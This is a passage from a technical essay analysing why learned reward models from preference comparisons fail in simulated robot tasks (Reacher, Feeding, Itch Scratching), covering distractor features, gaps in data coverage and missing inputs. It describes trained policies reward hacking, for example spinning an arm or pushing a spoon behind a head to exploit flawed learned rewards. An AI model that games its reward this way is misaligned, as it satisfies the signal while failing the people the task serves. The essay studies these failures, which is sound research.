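The readings for distance and torque do need some care, because the correct slope for these inputs has no fixed sign. The true reward contains $-\lVert p\rVert$, where $p$ is the gap, and its slope with respect to the $y$ component is

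$$\frac{\partial(-\lVert p\rVert)}{\partial p_y}=-\frac{p_y}{\lVert p\rVert}.$$

The true reward's slope with respect to $p_y$ is negative when the fingertip is above the target, where an increase in $p_y$ is bad, and positive when it is below, where an increase is good. Likewise, the penalty $-a_2^2$ on the second torque has slope $-2a_2$, which is positive whenever the torque is negative. If the learned reward's slope with respect to $a_2$ is positive throughout a run, it is wrong unless the torque is always negative. A chart of slopes can therefore show that the learned reward treats these inputs wrongly only if their values are also recorded.

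The saliency evidence is strongest for angular velocity, because its correct slope is zero in every state and in either direction. Any consistent positive slope is therefore a mistake.

Even here, the map shows only that the model rewards speed, and Michaud and colleagues' grid world showed that a reward model can use the wrong evidence without doing much damage. The ablation does show an effect on the policy, but it doesn't isolate the velocities as the cause of the spinning, because the improvement came from removing the angles and the target coordinates as well. A more specific test would remove only the velocities. Another would cap the velocity that enters the reward model at its highest value in the training data and check whether the arm still spins.

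### How a weak correlation acquires a weight

It isn't obvious why a model with direct access to the distance should put any weight on velocity. A simple linear model shows how this can happen. Suppose that the reward for a trajectory is $w_xX+w_zZ$, where $X$ is the total of a causal feature and $Z$ is the total of a distractor. For comparison $k$, let $\Delta X_k$ and $\Delta Z_k$ be the winner's totals minus the loser's, and let $P_k$ be the probability that the model gives to the winner. One step of ordinary gradient descent on the cross-entropy loss changes the weights in proportion to

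$$\sum_k(1-P_k)\,\Delta X_k\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sum_k(1-P_k)\,\Delta Z_k.$$

If both weights start at zero, every $P_k$ is 0.5, so the first step moves each weight in proportion to winners' average lead on that feature. If winners lead by an average of 1 unit on the causal feature and 0.05 on the distractor, the distractor gets 5% as much weight as the causal feature.

Later training steps can correct this, because $w_z$ falls whenever the trajectory with more of the distractor loses a comparison. But the factor $1-P_k$ shrinks as the model becomes confident, and by then the causal feature may have widened the reward gaps between trajectories so far that these corrections are small. Training then does little to remove a small weight that hardly affects the model's predictions.

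Adam, the optimisation method that Tien and colleagues used, can give the distractor more weight early in training. It divides each weight's update by the recent size of that weight's gradient, so weights with small gradients keep up with the others. In this linear example, its first step moves both weights by the same amount, however weak the distractor's correlation is. A real reward network is not linear and starts from random weights, so the example doesn't predict the exact slopes in Reacher. It does show that a small weight on an irrelevant input is a normal result of training.

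### Why a small weight can dominate the reward

In the recordings, each input stays within the range that the recorded policies produced. The learned reward does not keep a policy trained on it within that range, and if the input's weight is positive, the policy can earn more reward by pushing the input above it.

An invented example with round numbers shows how much difference this makes. Suppose that the learned reward at each step is

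$$\hat r=-D+0.05\,v,$$

where $D$ is the distance from fingertip to target, never more than 0.4, and $v$ is the speed of a joint. The true reward in this example is just $-D$. In the recordings, $v$ never exceeds 4, so speed adds at most 0.2 to the learned reward. At a speed of 40 it adds 2.0.

In one kind of 50-step run, the arm rests on the target throughout and has a learned return of zero. In another, also 50 steps long, the arm is folded at a distance of 0.4 and spins at a constant speed.

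| Speed of the folded arm | Reward from speed, per step | Learned reward per step | Learned return over 50 steps | Chance that spinning beats resting on the target, per the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.4 | −20 | Practically 0 |
| 4 (highest in the data) | 0.2 | −0.2 | −10 | 0.005% |
| 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 40 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 80 | Practically 100% |

The true return of the folded arm is −20 in every row. The model rates the folded arm as bad with high confidence at every speed in the data, but at a speed of 40, which is outside the data, it rates the same posture as good with equal confidence. The actual Reacher model's rating of the folded arm reversed in the same way once the arm spun.

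The example also shows why held-out comparisons barely reveal the fault, which causes errors only when two recordings have similar average distances. If the recordings differ by 0.5 in average speed, the speed term shifts their comparison by 0.025 per step, so it can reverse their order only if their average distances are within 0.025 of each other. The actual Reacher model's held-out accuracy is consistent with such errors.

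Some inputs can be exploited much further than others. Gym's *Reacher*, the documentation page for the simulated task, limits each torque to between −1 and 1 but sets no bounds on the other eleven inputs. Changing a torque from one extreme to the other can alter a linear reward by at most twice the torque's weight. The simulator's physics must limit joint speed somewhere, but nothing in the specification keeps that limit near the recorded speeds. The learned penalty on the first torque could therefore be much larger per unit than the reward for speed and still fail to stop the spinning.

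How a neural network's output changes beyond its training data depends on the units it uses. Rectified linear units, a common type, output zero below a threshold and rise linearly above it. A network built from them is made of linear pieces, so its slope in any one direction eventually becomes constant, and the error then grows in proportion to speed. Units whose output levels off would limit the error. In Reacher, Tien and colleagues measured the slopes during the policy's own spinning run, so the slight positive slope they found was still present at speeds far above those in the recordings.

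The failure requires both a wrong weight and a policy that leaves the range of the data. If the arm's speed is capped at 4, the invented reward model is harmless, because the arm earns the most reward by staying on or very near the target while moving as the arms in the recordings did. The distractor explanation partly overlaps with the explanation based on gaps in the data, since recordings of arms that spin at 40 and miss the target would have exposed the wrong weight.

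### Random features and features that move with success

People often use "distractor" for any irrelevant input, including random noise such as static from a broken sensor. This noise is less dangerous than an input that tends to change when the agent succeeds.

Pure noise has no lasting correlation with the reward, but it will have some in any finite data set. For $n$ independent trajectories, the typical size of a chance correlation is about $1/\sqrt n$, which is 0.16 for the smallest data set in the robot study (40 trajectories), 0.09 for the medium one (120) and 0.06 for the largest (324). The number of comparisons doesn't affect this size, because they all reuse the same trajectories. A larger chance correlation becomes likely when there are many noise inputs. With 21 independent noise inputs, as many as there are distractors in Feeding, the probability that at least one has a correlation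 more than twice the typical size is about 60%.

More data reduces chance correlations, and fresh recordings reveal them, because a correlation that arises by chance in one set of trajectories will usually be absent from another. The policy also can't exploit noise that it doesn't control. Putting weight on sensor static makes the reward erratic, which may slow learning, but the arm can't earn more reward from the static by moving differently.

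Collecting more recordings in the same way does not remove a feature's correlation with success. Held-out comparisons contain the same correlation, so the model scores better on them by using the feature. Calm water in the glass-carrying task from Chen and colleagues is a clear example of such a feature.

Whether the policy can control the feature matters as much as the correlation. In Reacher, the target's coordinates stay fixed during a run, so if the reward model simply added a bonus for targets on the left, the policy could not affect the bonus and its best movements would stay the same. The coordinates may still do harm if the network combines them with other inputs. The policy has full influence over angular velocity, so it can exploit a mistake about that feature even if the correlation behind the mistake was slight.

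It isn't clear which type of correlation led the Reacher model to favor turning in the positive direction. The true reward is the same for a movement and its mirror image, so neither direction is inherently better. The expert that generated the recordings may have usually turned that way when it reached well, in which case held-out recordings from the same expert would contain the same habit. Or the correlation may have been an accident of a few hundred runs. The small rise in held-out accuracy after the distractors were removed fits an accident somewhat better, but all eight were removed together, so the rise can't settle the question for velocity.

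### Where removing the distractors did not help

Tien and colleagues report that removing distractors generally helped on the other tasks, except Feeding. Their estimates of how far each policy moved from the reward model's training data show this split. The estimates are symmetric KL divergences, so larger numbers mean a greater shift.

| Task | With distractors | Without distractors |
|---|---|---|
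| Itch Scratching | 18.7 | 8.6 |
| Feeding | 4.7 | 7.0 |

Without the distractors, the policy stayed closer to the data in Itch Scratching, as the distractor explanation predicts, but moved further from it in Feeding. If the two directional divergences are equal, the typical ratio between a pair's probabilities in the two sources rose from about 11 to about 33 in Feeding. The figures have no measure of spread, so the 2.3 increase in divergence may be partly chance, but it does not support the view that distractors drove the Feeding policy out of the data.

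The result in Itch Scratching was better, but the robot still failed to scratch after Tien and colleagues removed the distractors. It also failed with more data and with larger reward models. The saliency map for this task showed unusually high weights on two components of the action, which correspond to two of the arm's joints. The action is part of the true reward, so removing the distractors leaves these inputs in the model.

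Someone who favours the distractor explanation could object that the Feeding test also deleted the spoon's current position, which the model may need. That loss could have offset some of the benefit of removing the distractors. The objection is reasonable, and repeating the test with the spoon's position kept would address it.

However, it would probably not make the explanation correct, because the main fault in Feeding is how the model used the signed difference between spoon and mouth, which it needs to judge whether the spoon has arrived.

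## The view that the data leave out the states the policy reaches

Tien and colleagues argue that the Feeding model misuses the signed difference between spoon and mouth because the recordings hardly ever show the spoon on the far side of the mouth. If they are right, the learned reward fits its data reasonably well, but the data lack the runs that would have corrected it.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a general theory of deep learning, treats reward hacking the same way. Feedback comes from one distribution of behaviour, and optimisation then relies on the reward model where the feedback barely constrains it. If such gaps are the cause, recordings of the missing states should help a lot, and more recordings like the existing ones should help little.

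### The far side of the mouth

In Tien and colleagues' plot of the Feeding recordings, the signed differences between the spoon and mouth positions are almost all on one side of zero, because nearly every run approaches the mouth from the front. As in the invented spoon example, the signed difference and the absolute distance carry the same information on that side, so the recordings give little evidence against a reward that keeps rising as the spoon moves behind the head.

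The saliency map fits this diagnosis. Over a run of the trained policy, the slope of the learned reward with respect to the difference stays roughly constant, whereas the slope of the true distance term should change. Let $x$ be the spoon's front-to-back position, negative in front of the mouth, and suppose the spoon is 5 cm off to one side. The slope of the negative distance with respect to $x$ is then $+0.99$ at 30 cm in front of the mouth, $+0.89$ at 10 cm in front, zero level with the mouth, and $-0.89$ at 10 cm behind. A constant positive slope is nearly right for most of the approach, but it has the wrong sign once the spoon is behind the mouth.

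The network could have represented a better function, an absolute value. An earlier version of the study describes its hidden units as leaky rectified linear units, which have one slope below zero and a steeper one above it, and two such units are enough to represent an absolute value. However, the recordings provided very little training signal for learning one.

The gap comes from how the experimenters made the recordings. The expert brings the spoon to the mouth and has no reason to move it further. Random actions mostly cancel out. If each of 200 random actions moved the spoon one unit forwards or backwards, it would typically end up about 14 units from where it started ($\sqrt{200}$), while a policy that always pushed the same way would move it 200 units. In a mixed run, the expert's actions also tend to undo the random ones. Neither source provides the steady push in the wrong direction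 needed to get the spoon behind someone's head.

Tien and colleagues found a similar skew in Itch Scratching. If the recordings mostly show the tool on one side of the itch, a reward that keeps rising in one direction fits them about as well as one that peaks at the itch. The slopes in this task's saliency map also stay fairly constant over a run.

The earlier version of the study reports another failure that looks like a gap in the data. Tien and colleagues gave a linear reward model some hand-made features and raw features from the simulator, and the model put a large weight on the force applied by the spoon or the scratching tool. In all the successful recordings, the robot made some contact with the mouth or the arm, while in most of the failed ones it dropped the food or swung its arm without touching anyone. The feeding robot learned to press on the person's head and torso, and the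 scratching robot pressed its tool against its own base.

Force is relevant in Feeding, where the true reward penalises pressing hard near the mouth, which counts against treating this case as another distractor. The model rewarded force even though the true reward sometimes penalises it. A few recordings of a robot pressing on a torso without feeding anyone would have been evidence against the weight the model gave to force. The calm-water task in the grid-world benchmark from Chen and colleagues has the same kind of gap, since its recordings don't show the agent standing still away from the goal.

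### What unlimited comparisons would determine

The theoretical case for the coverage view starts from what perfect coverage would achieve. Skalse and colleagues showed that unlimited comparisons of whole trajectories, by judges who err as the Bradley–Terry formula predicts, leave open only shaping terms and the rewards of unreachable transitions. Comparisons of *fragments* of trajectories determine even more. A fragment may start anywhere and may be as short as one transition, or even empty. If judges compare a single transition with an empty fragment many times and prefer the transition with probability $p$, its reward is

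$$R=\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

taking the judges' noise to have the standard scale. Unlimited comparisons of this kind fix the reward of every transition that the environment allows. Real clips have a minimum length, though, and Skalse and colleagues leave the effect of length limits to future work.

Error-free labels determine less about the reward. Unlimited error-free comparisons of fragments always reveal the order of the individual transitions' rewards and which of them are positive. In some environments they also determine the reward up to its scale, and in others they determine nothing more. For comparisons of whole trajectories, the kind of data in the robot study, Skalse and colleagues prove only a lower limit on the ambiguity. The scale, the shaping terms and the rewards of unreachable transitions certainly remain undetermined, and other things may too.

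A finite set of recordings also does not determine the reward of transitions missing from it. The policy can reach many of these transitions, so this ambiguity can cause harm, unlike the ambiguity about unreachable ones.

Skalse and colleagues similarly can give no guarantee for a reward learned in one environment and used to train a policy in another if the reachable states are very different, because the learned reward in the new environment will depend mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias. The feeding robot stays in the same environment, but its policy visits states that the recorded policies avoided, and the learned reward there has equally little support from data.

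Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, reach a compatible result from the training loss itself. They show that the average Bradley–Terry loss equals

$$C+\sum_{\{A,B\}} f_{AB}\;D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{AB}\,\|\,\hat p_{AB}\big),$$

where $C$ doesn't depend on the model, $f_{AB}$ is the share of comparisons that involve the pair $A$ and $B$, $p_{AB}$ is the true probability that a judge prefers $A$, and $\hat p_{AB}$ is the model's estimate of it. A pair that the data source never produces has $f_{AB}=0$, so the model pays nothing for getting it wrong. With a flexible enough model and enough data, training recovers the right probability for practically every pair that the source does produce. The theory therefore predicts high held-out accuracy however bad the reward is elsewhere.

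This guarantee assumes that a Bradley–Terry model can express the true probabilities. Error-free labels violate this assumption because they imply probabilities of exactly 1, which require an infinite gap in reward. Once a network orders every training pair correctly, scaling up all its rewards always lowers the loss, so the scale of the learned rewards depends partly on when training stops.

Even the recorded states are less well covered than they seem, because the labels apply only to whole trajectories, and many different assignments of reward to individual steps give the same totals. If a run spends five of its 200 steps behind the head, those steps barely affect its total. If the run also spills the food, the model can rank it below the expert's runs while still giving those five steps too much reward. A few recordings of states behind the head may therefore do little to correct the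 reward there.

### What more recordings of the same kind did

Tien and colleagues trained reward models on three data sets of increasing size. They generated the trajectories the same way for all three, and each data set contains every possible pair of its trajectories. The last row shows results for policies trained on the true reward.

| Trajectories | Comparisons | Reacher, true return | Feeding, success rate | Itch Scratching, success rate |
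|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 780 | −13.3 | 0.057 | near 0 |
| 120 | 7,140 | −11.9 | 0.437 | near 0 |
| 324 | 52,326 | −42.7 | 0.603 | 0.013 |
| True-reward policy | – | −5.6 | 0.990 | 0.970 |

More data of the same kind improved feeding substantially, but the gain shrank from 38 percentage points to 17 even though each step roughly tripled the number of recordings. With the most data, the reward model still scored the policy trained on it above one that nearly always succeeds. Plausibly, the extra recordings made the learned reward more accurate for getting food into the mouth, which they show often, and left it about as wrong behind the head as before.

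The Reacher result is harder to explain. The policy's true return was more than three times as negative with the largest data set as with the smallest. This counts against the idea that the model's weight on joint velocity came from a chance correlation, because chance correlations shrink as the data set grows. The coverage view doesn't predict a decline either, but it is compatible with one. If the data don't determine the reward for a fast-spinning arm, training on a new data set may raise or lower that reward. This explanation is a guess, and with only three seeds, some of the drop may be due to chance.

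### Why quantity is not coverage

The largest data set has 67 times as many comparisons as the smallest, but only 8 times as many trajectories. Most of the growth in comparisons therefore comes from pairing the same trajectories in more ways, which adds no new states.

New runs from the same source add states, but they are unlikely to include rare ones. Suppose that one run in a thousand took the spoon well behind the head. The chance that a data set contains at least one such run would be 4% with 40 trajectories, 11% with 120 and 28% with 324. A person recording the missing behaviour deliberately would need only one attempt. Once a policy has learned to push past the mouth, it reaches those states in run after run.

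*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (2026) gives a precise condition for coverage when the reward is a weighted sum of features. For each compared pair, let $\delta$ be the vector of differences between the two trajectories' feature totals. The data have uniform coverage if, for every unit vector $v$, the average of $(v\cdot\delta)^2$ is at least some positive constant times the length of a run. This requires the compared trajectories to differ along every combination of features.

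Recordings made only in front of the mouth fail this test. Let the features be the signed distance $s$ and the absolute distance $u$. In front of the mouth $s=-u$, so $s+u$ is zero at every step and its total is the same for every recording. Adding $c(s+u)$ to the true distance term $-u$ therefore leaves all the comparisons unchanged, for any number $c$. At a distance $u$ behind the mouth, where $s=u$, the reward becomes $(2c-1)u$. It falls with distance if $c$ is 0, as it should, stays flat if $c$ is 0.5, and rises if $c$ is 1. The average of $(v\cdot\delta)^2$ in this direction is zero whether there are 780 comparisons or 52,326.

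Pukdee and colleagues find that how quickly training recovers the scores depends on the margin between the compared items and on how well the comparisons connect the items to each other. The robot data are as well connected as possible, since they include a comparison between every pair of trajectories. These comparisons help to rank the recorded runs but provide no information about behaviour that no recording contains.

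The choice of recordings also matters in *Rewarding DINO* (2026), which trains reward models on camera images from simulated tasks that already have a reward function. The paper notes that a robot acting at random mostly stays in one place, while an expert's runs tend to resemble each other. The robot study's recordings are mixtures of these two kinds of behaviour. *Rewarding DINO* checks coverage of rewards and of the robot's positions separately, because broad coverage of one doesn't imply broad coverage of the other. The Feeding data cover a wide range of rewards, from expert to random, but only part of the space around the head. Even after broad coverage of both was ensured in *Rewarding DINO*, about half of the samples could be discarded as near-duplicates.

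*Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) tested the effect of coverage by training the same world model on equal numbers of robot runs from two stages of a policy's training, the final stage and an earlier one with more varied behaviour. The model trained on the more varied runs, which included failures, predicted held-out episodes better on both tasks and at every time horizon tested. This supports the coverage view only by analogy, because a world model predicts what happens next rather than what a judge prefers.

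### Where a gap does no harm

Tien and colleagues also found misidentification in Lunar Lander, but in HalfCheetah they found it only with the smallest data set. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot has to run forwards as fast as it can. The true reward depends mainly on forward velocity, which the reward model observes directly.

Earlier work on HalfCheetah had succeeded with far less data. In *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019) recorded one run from each of 100 stages of a policy's training and kept only the worst 9, 12 or 24. In all three cases, policies trained on the resulting rewards travelled significantly further than the best recorded run. The largest of these sets, with 24 runs, gives only 276 distinct pairs, about half a percent of the largest set in the robot study.

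None of these recordings showed good running, but this large gap did no harm, probably because the true reward follows the same trend beyond the data. If faster was better in every recording, a network that extends the trend in a straight line is also right about higher speeds. In Feeding, the true reward stops rising and starts falling at the mouth, right at the edge of the data. In the earlier version of their paper, Tien and colleagues remark that their three main tasks all involve moving a hand or a tool towards a target, while previous successes came from running tasks and Atari games. The lander also has a target, the pad where it must come to rest.

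Brown and colleagues had other advantages. They trained on pairs of short clips, averaged the rewards of five networks, and added a hand-written penalty on joint torques, which would discourage flailing regardless of what the networks had learned.

In one of their Atari results, a trend that holds in the recordings reverses for better play. In Pong, the best of their twelve recordings lost by 6 points, and the average one by about 16. A game ends when one side reaches 21 points, so a narrower loss lasts longer, and longer losing games tend to be better ones. The recordings contained no wins, so they could not show that a quick win is better still. The learned reward ended up favouring long games with no clear winner, and the policy lost by 2 points on average. A policy can still do well when the learned reward extrapolates poorly. In Q\*bert, another Atari game, the learned reward tracked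 true scores poorly outside the recordings, yet the policy scored about 32,000 points, compared with 800 for the best recording.

The HalfCheetah result therefore has two possible explanations. The reward may have been easy to learn because it depends mainly on a single visible feature, or because it never starts to fall as speed increases. The published tasks don't separate these explanations, since the tasks that went wrong have both a target and a more complicated reward. A version of HalfCheetah could reward a moderate speed most and use only recordings of slower running. Its reward would still depend mainly on one feature, but would fall above the target speed. The coverage view predicts that the resulting policy would run too fast.

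### Recordings made in other ways

To test whether the recordings were at fault, Tien and colleagues also made them with a method from Brown and colleagues, which records a policy at different stages of its training. In the earlier version of the study, they recorded 20 runs at each of 1%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 80% and 100% of the way through training. In Reacher, the random-action method did at least as well, and they concluded that the source of the recordings did not cause the failures.

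The comparison shows only that replacing one common data-collection method with another doesn't fix the failure on Reacher. It doesn't include Feeding, where the skew is documented. Coverage could still matter, because both methods start from a policy that is learning, or has learned, to do the task properly, and neither is designed to record the mistakes that a faulty reward would encourage.

Human demonstrators can supply some of the missing data. For the Feeding task, a person steered the robot through 8 successful runs, 7 failures and 5 partial successes, such as spilling some of the food and delivering the rest. A reward model trained on these 20 runs produced a better policy than one trained on 20 runs with random actions, and it took 120 random-action runs to come close. This is the study's most direct sign that the content of recordings can matter more than their number, although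 the reward model was linear and used hand-made features, such as the distance to the mouth. The human recordings also did not fully prevent causal confusion.

A weakness of the coverage view is that it can explain any ranking error after the fact. Whenever a learned reward ranks a failing run above a successful one, a comparison of those two runs would contradict it, so one can always find a comparison that the data should have included. The view is substantive only if adding such comparisons corrects the reward, and misidentification persisted when Tien and colleagues collected new comparisons from the policy during training.

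Itch Scratching is the hardest case for this view. The recordings include runs by an expert that nearly always succeeds, so the reward model was trained on plenty of good scratching. The trained robot does bring its tool near the itch, but success stayed near zero at every data set size. A skew in the approach, which could explain a tool that overshoots the arm, doesn't readily explain why the robot gets close to the right place and then fails to make the right movement.

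## The view that the model lacks the information it needs

The scratching robot's reward model may have been unable to distinguish a scratch from other movements near the itch. This can happen if the model's input omits something the true reward depends on, which is called partial observability. It can also happen if the input contains all the necessary information, but in a form from which the model fails to extract what matters. Tien and colleagues tested both possibilities by hiding the food from the reward model in Feeding and giving the reward model in Itch Scratching a ready-made signal for a successful scratch.

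### Feeding with the food hidden

The simulator's standard observation in Feeding has 25 numbers, which cover the spoon, the person's head, the robot's joints and the force on the person. None of them describes the food. The reward model also receives seven numbers that describe the action, and Tien and colleagues added eight more for the main experiment. Four of these describe the food: how much is in the mouth, how much is on the floor, how much has hit the person, and how fast it enters the mouth.

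In the hidden-food experiment, the reward model had no information about the food, although the true reward that determined the labels still depended on it.

| Policy trained on | True return | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, all causal features in the model's input | 126.1 | 0.973 |
| Learned reward, food hidden from the model | −120.8 | 0.040 |
| True reward, food hidden from the policy | 128.9 | 0.990 |

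When its reward model received no information about the food, the robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food. The policy trained on the true reward also had no information about the food, but it almost always succeeded.

A policy and a reward model need information for different purposes. A policy has to choose actions that tend to turn out well, which it can learn to do without detecting spills. During training, the simulator computes the true reward using complete information about the food, so the reward drops when food falls, and the learning algorithm makes the movements that led to the drop less likely. If the spoon starts out loaded and steady movement keeps it loaded, the policy can succeed using only the spoon's angle and position. A policy without information about the food would probably do much worse in a task where it had to detect a spill and go back for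 more food.

The reward model has to evaluate what happened during a run, but it scores each step from that step's input alone. If the spoon tips halfway through, loses its food, and is level again when it reaches the mouth, the model gives that arrival the same score as the arrival of a full spoon.

Even so, the visible inputs could have supported a useful reward. Let $\pi(x)$ be the action that the successful policy takes when the visible input is $x$. The reward

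$$\hat r(x,a)=-\lVert a-\pi(x)\rVert^2$$

depends only on visible inputs and the action, and a policy that maximised it would feed the person about as well as the successful policy does. It would probably order most of the recordings correctly too, because recordings with fewer random actions tend to be better. The hidden food therefore explains why the model could not recover the true reward, but not why training arrived at such a harmful one.

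### How a missing input changes the other weights

The saliency maps suggest that, without information about the food, the model put more weight on one joint angle, two components of the action, and one component of the gap between spoon and mouth. The joint angle has no role in the true reward, so relying on it is causal confusion in the narrow sense.

The other weights are less clear evidence. Tien and colleagues write that the two action components don't affect the true reward, but the true reward penalises the size of the action, and they list the action as a causal input. They also note that the model with full information weights the gap similarly, so hiding the food can't be the only cause of that weight.

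A linear example with invented numbers shows how a missing input can shift weight onto both relevant and irrelevant features. Suppose that the true return is $-D+2F$, where $D$ is the total distance between spoon and mouth and $F$ is the amount of food delivered. Suppose also that in every recording

$$F=10-0.5D+0.3J,$$

where $J$ is the total of some joint angle. A model that cannot use $F$ can substitute this expression for it and get

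$$-D+2(10-0.5D+0.3J)=20-2D+0.6J.$$

The weight on distance has doubled, and the joint angle now has a weight of 0.6. The new formula gives exactly the right return for every recording. It stops working when a policy breaks the link between distance and food, as in the second run below.

| Run | Distance $D$ | Joint total $J$ | Food $F$ | True return | Learned return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful approach, as in the recordings | 6 | 0 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
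| Hasty approach that spills everything | 4 | 5 | 0 | −4 | 15 |

The learned reward scores the hasty run 7 points higher than the alternative, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives the hasty run a 99.9% chance of being preferred, even though it scores 12 points lower under the true reward.

A recording of the hasty run would contradict these weights, so this failure is partly due to missing data. But new recordings help only to the extent that the visible inputs differ between runs. If one run feeds the person and another spills the food while all the visible inputs stay the same, the model must give both the same return, however many comparisons it trains on.

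The distance measurements suggest that hiding the food did more damage than the faults in the earlier experiments. The formula $\rho=1-2D_{\text{EPIC}}^2$, from the section on the robot simulations, converts each EPIC distance $D_{\text{EPIC}}$ into a correlation $\rho$ between the standardised rewards.

| Reward model | EPIC distance from the true reward, recordings | EPIC distance from the true reward, policy's data | Correlations |
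|---|---|---|---|
| All causal features | 0.165 | 0.309 | 0.95 and 0.81 |
| Food hidden | 0.684 | 0.699 | 0.06 and 0.02 |

The reward learned without information about the food was almost unrelated to the true reward, even on the recordings used for training. Tien and colleagues point out that this differs from the other causes of failure they studied, where the distance between the learned and true rewards on the recordings did not predict how well the policy would do.

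The low correlation does not prove that the model ordered the recordings badly, because EPIC compares rewards for single steps, whereas the labels compare whole runs. If much of the true reward comes in bursts as food enters the mouth, a model that cannot observe the food will miss those bursts, but it may still rank runs correctly by other signs of careful movement.

The hidden-food policy also moved much further from the recordings. Its symmetric KL divergence was 45.7, compared with 4.7 under full information, though the exact size of such a high value means little.

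### Two results for fully informed Feeding

The success rate of 97.3% with full information conflicts with the main experiment, where policies trained on a learned reward succeeded 60.3% of the time, even though both reward models supposedly had every causal feature. The true returns also conflict, at 126.1 and −27.4 respectively. The paper documents no difference in set-up that would explain the gap, and it treats Feeding with full information as a failure in one place and a success in another. The public code from Tien and colleagues doesn't resolve the conflict, because its description of the input fits both experiments.

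The higher figure might come from a single training run or from a larger network, but both explanations are guesses. If one of the three runs behind the 60.3% average had succeeded 97.3% of the time, the other two would have averaged 41.8%, which is quite possible. A larger network might explain the figure because Feeding with the largest data set was the only case where more capacity steadily helped.

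Hiding the food looks very harmful, since 0.040 is far below either figure. The uncertainty matters more for the distractor experiment. The fully informed model's divergence of 4.7 is also the value given there for Feeding with distractors, which suggests that Tien and colleagues reused one model as a baseline. If that model's policy already succeeded 97% of the time, removing the distractors could hardly have improved it.

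The earlier version of the study includes a smaller case of missing information. Tien and colleagues trained a linear reward model for Reacher on hand-made features that left out the size of the action, which the true reward penalises. The resulting policy had an average return of −18.5, below the −3.75 they considered good, and they thought the omission was probably why.

### Working out what the input leaves out

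A reward model with a memory could sometimes infer what it cannot observe. If the spoon tipped over earlier in the run, the food is probably gone, even if the spoon is level now. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse this approach. Their learner keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible hidden state given all the observations and actions so far. The reward for a belief $b$ and an action $a$ is the average over the hidden states $s$:

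$$r_b(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a).$$

For example, suppose that a level spoon at the mouth is worth 10 if it holds food and 0 if it's empty. The believed probability that it holds food might be 0.95 after a steady approach and 0.1 after a tipped one, so the rewards would be 9.5 and 1. A model that uses only the current observation has to give both arrivals the same reward.

The learner needs a model of how the hidden state changes, and errors in that model can build up each time the learner updates its belief about the state. Zolnouri and Cayci bound the resulting error in the learned reward by a sum of terms. One term shrinks as the number of comparisons grows, but the term for errors in the environment model does not, so more comparisons can't make up for a poor model of when food falls.

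They can prove that the belief error stays limited when

$$(1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)<1.$$

$\kappa_P$ is the smallest overlap between the next-state distributions that follow from any two states under the same action, and $\kappa_\Phi$ is the smallest overlap between the observations that any two states produce. Both lie between 0 and 1. If some pair of states is easy to tell apart, as two distant spoon positions are, $\kappa_\Phi$ is zero and $\kappa_P$ has to exceed 0.75. The next state would then have to depend very little on the current one. That isn't true of a robot arm, because the spoon's next position depends on its present one and food on the floor stays there. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so memory might still help a feeding robot, but this guarantee doesn't cover that case. The paper's experiments are synthetic, and it leaves policy training to future work.

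### When the information is there but hard to use

In Itch Scratching, the reward model's input included the tool's position and force at the current and previous steps, along with its distance from the itch. The conditions for a scratch must all hold at once, so one can write them as a product:

$$\text{scratch}=\mathbf 1[\text{tool near the itch}]\times\mathbf 1[\text{contact point has moved enough}]\times\mathbf 1[\text{gentle contact}].$$

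Each factor is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and movement means distance from the last contact point. The reward for moving the tool is therefore large when the tool is touching the itch gently and zero when it is in the air.

A reward model can approximate this rule on the recordings by adding the conditions instead of multiplying them. The next table gives invented numbers for 200-step runs, with one point per step for each condition that holds.

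| Run | Real scratches | Conditions met per step, on average | Score from adding them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 0 | 0.5 | 100 |
| Expert scratching | 50 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Circling close to the itch without touching it | 0 | 2 | 400 |

The additive score ranks the expert above random movement, as it must to fit the labels. But a policy can score higher than the expert by keeping the tool near the itch and always moving, without making contact. The robot behaved rather like this. It circled near the itch in the main experiment and hovered around it without scratching in the earlier version of the study.

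Tien and colleagues suspect that the model picks up simple correlations that involve only a few inputs and hold throughout a run, and that these correlations keep it from learning a relation in which each input matters only in a particular context. The nearly constant slopes in the saliency map fit that explanation. Labels for whole runs help little because they do not show which steps contained a scratch.

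Adding comparisons, enlarging the network and removing distractors all failed to produce a robot that scratched properly. Performance rose sharply when Tien and colleagues added one input indicating whether the robot had just scratched successfully. The reward model then only had to learn a positive weight on that input.

The earlier version of the study offers further support. A linear model trained on 2,000 comparisons, using hand-made features that corresponded directly to the terms of the true reward, led to a success rate of 90.7% in Itch Scratching. The neural network in the main experiment led to 1.3% with 52,326 comparisons. However, the two setups differed in several ways at once. The linear model had no distracting raw features, and Tien and colleagues trained it only on pairs at least 60 places apart in the ranking of recordings.

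The indicator experiment is more controlled, but the indicator may have added information as well as saving the model a calculation. The movement condition depends on where the tool last touched the target, while the input gives the tool's position one step earlier. These positions are the same if the tool was touching the target on the previous step. If the tool had lifted off for a few steps, the input no longer contained the earlier contact point, and the indicator supplied the missing information. Tien and colleagues regard the inputs as complete, which may be true when contact is continuous.

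The policy's KL divergence from the recordings was 15.6 without the indicator and 8.570 with it, so the indicator seems to have kept the policy closer to the data. But the distractor experiment also reports 8.570, for Itch Scratching without distractors. Both comparisons may therefore include the same model, which had the indicator and no distractors. If so, the distractor comparison in this task used models that already had the indicator, and its result may not hold for models without it.

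### When the judge lacks the information

The labels in these robot experiments were correct, but a human judge's labels can be wrong if the judge misses part of what happened. Someone watching the feeding robot on video might prefer a run that spilled food off camera. Giving the reward model a count of the spilled food would not correct this, because the model would still be trained on labels that ignored the spill. Fixing the problem requires either a better view for the judge or a learning method that accounts for what the judge could not see.

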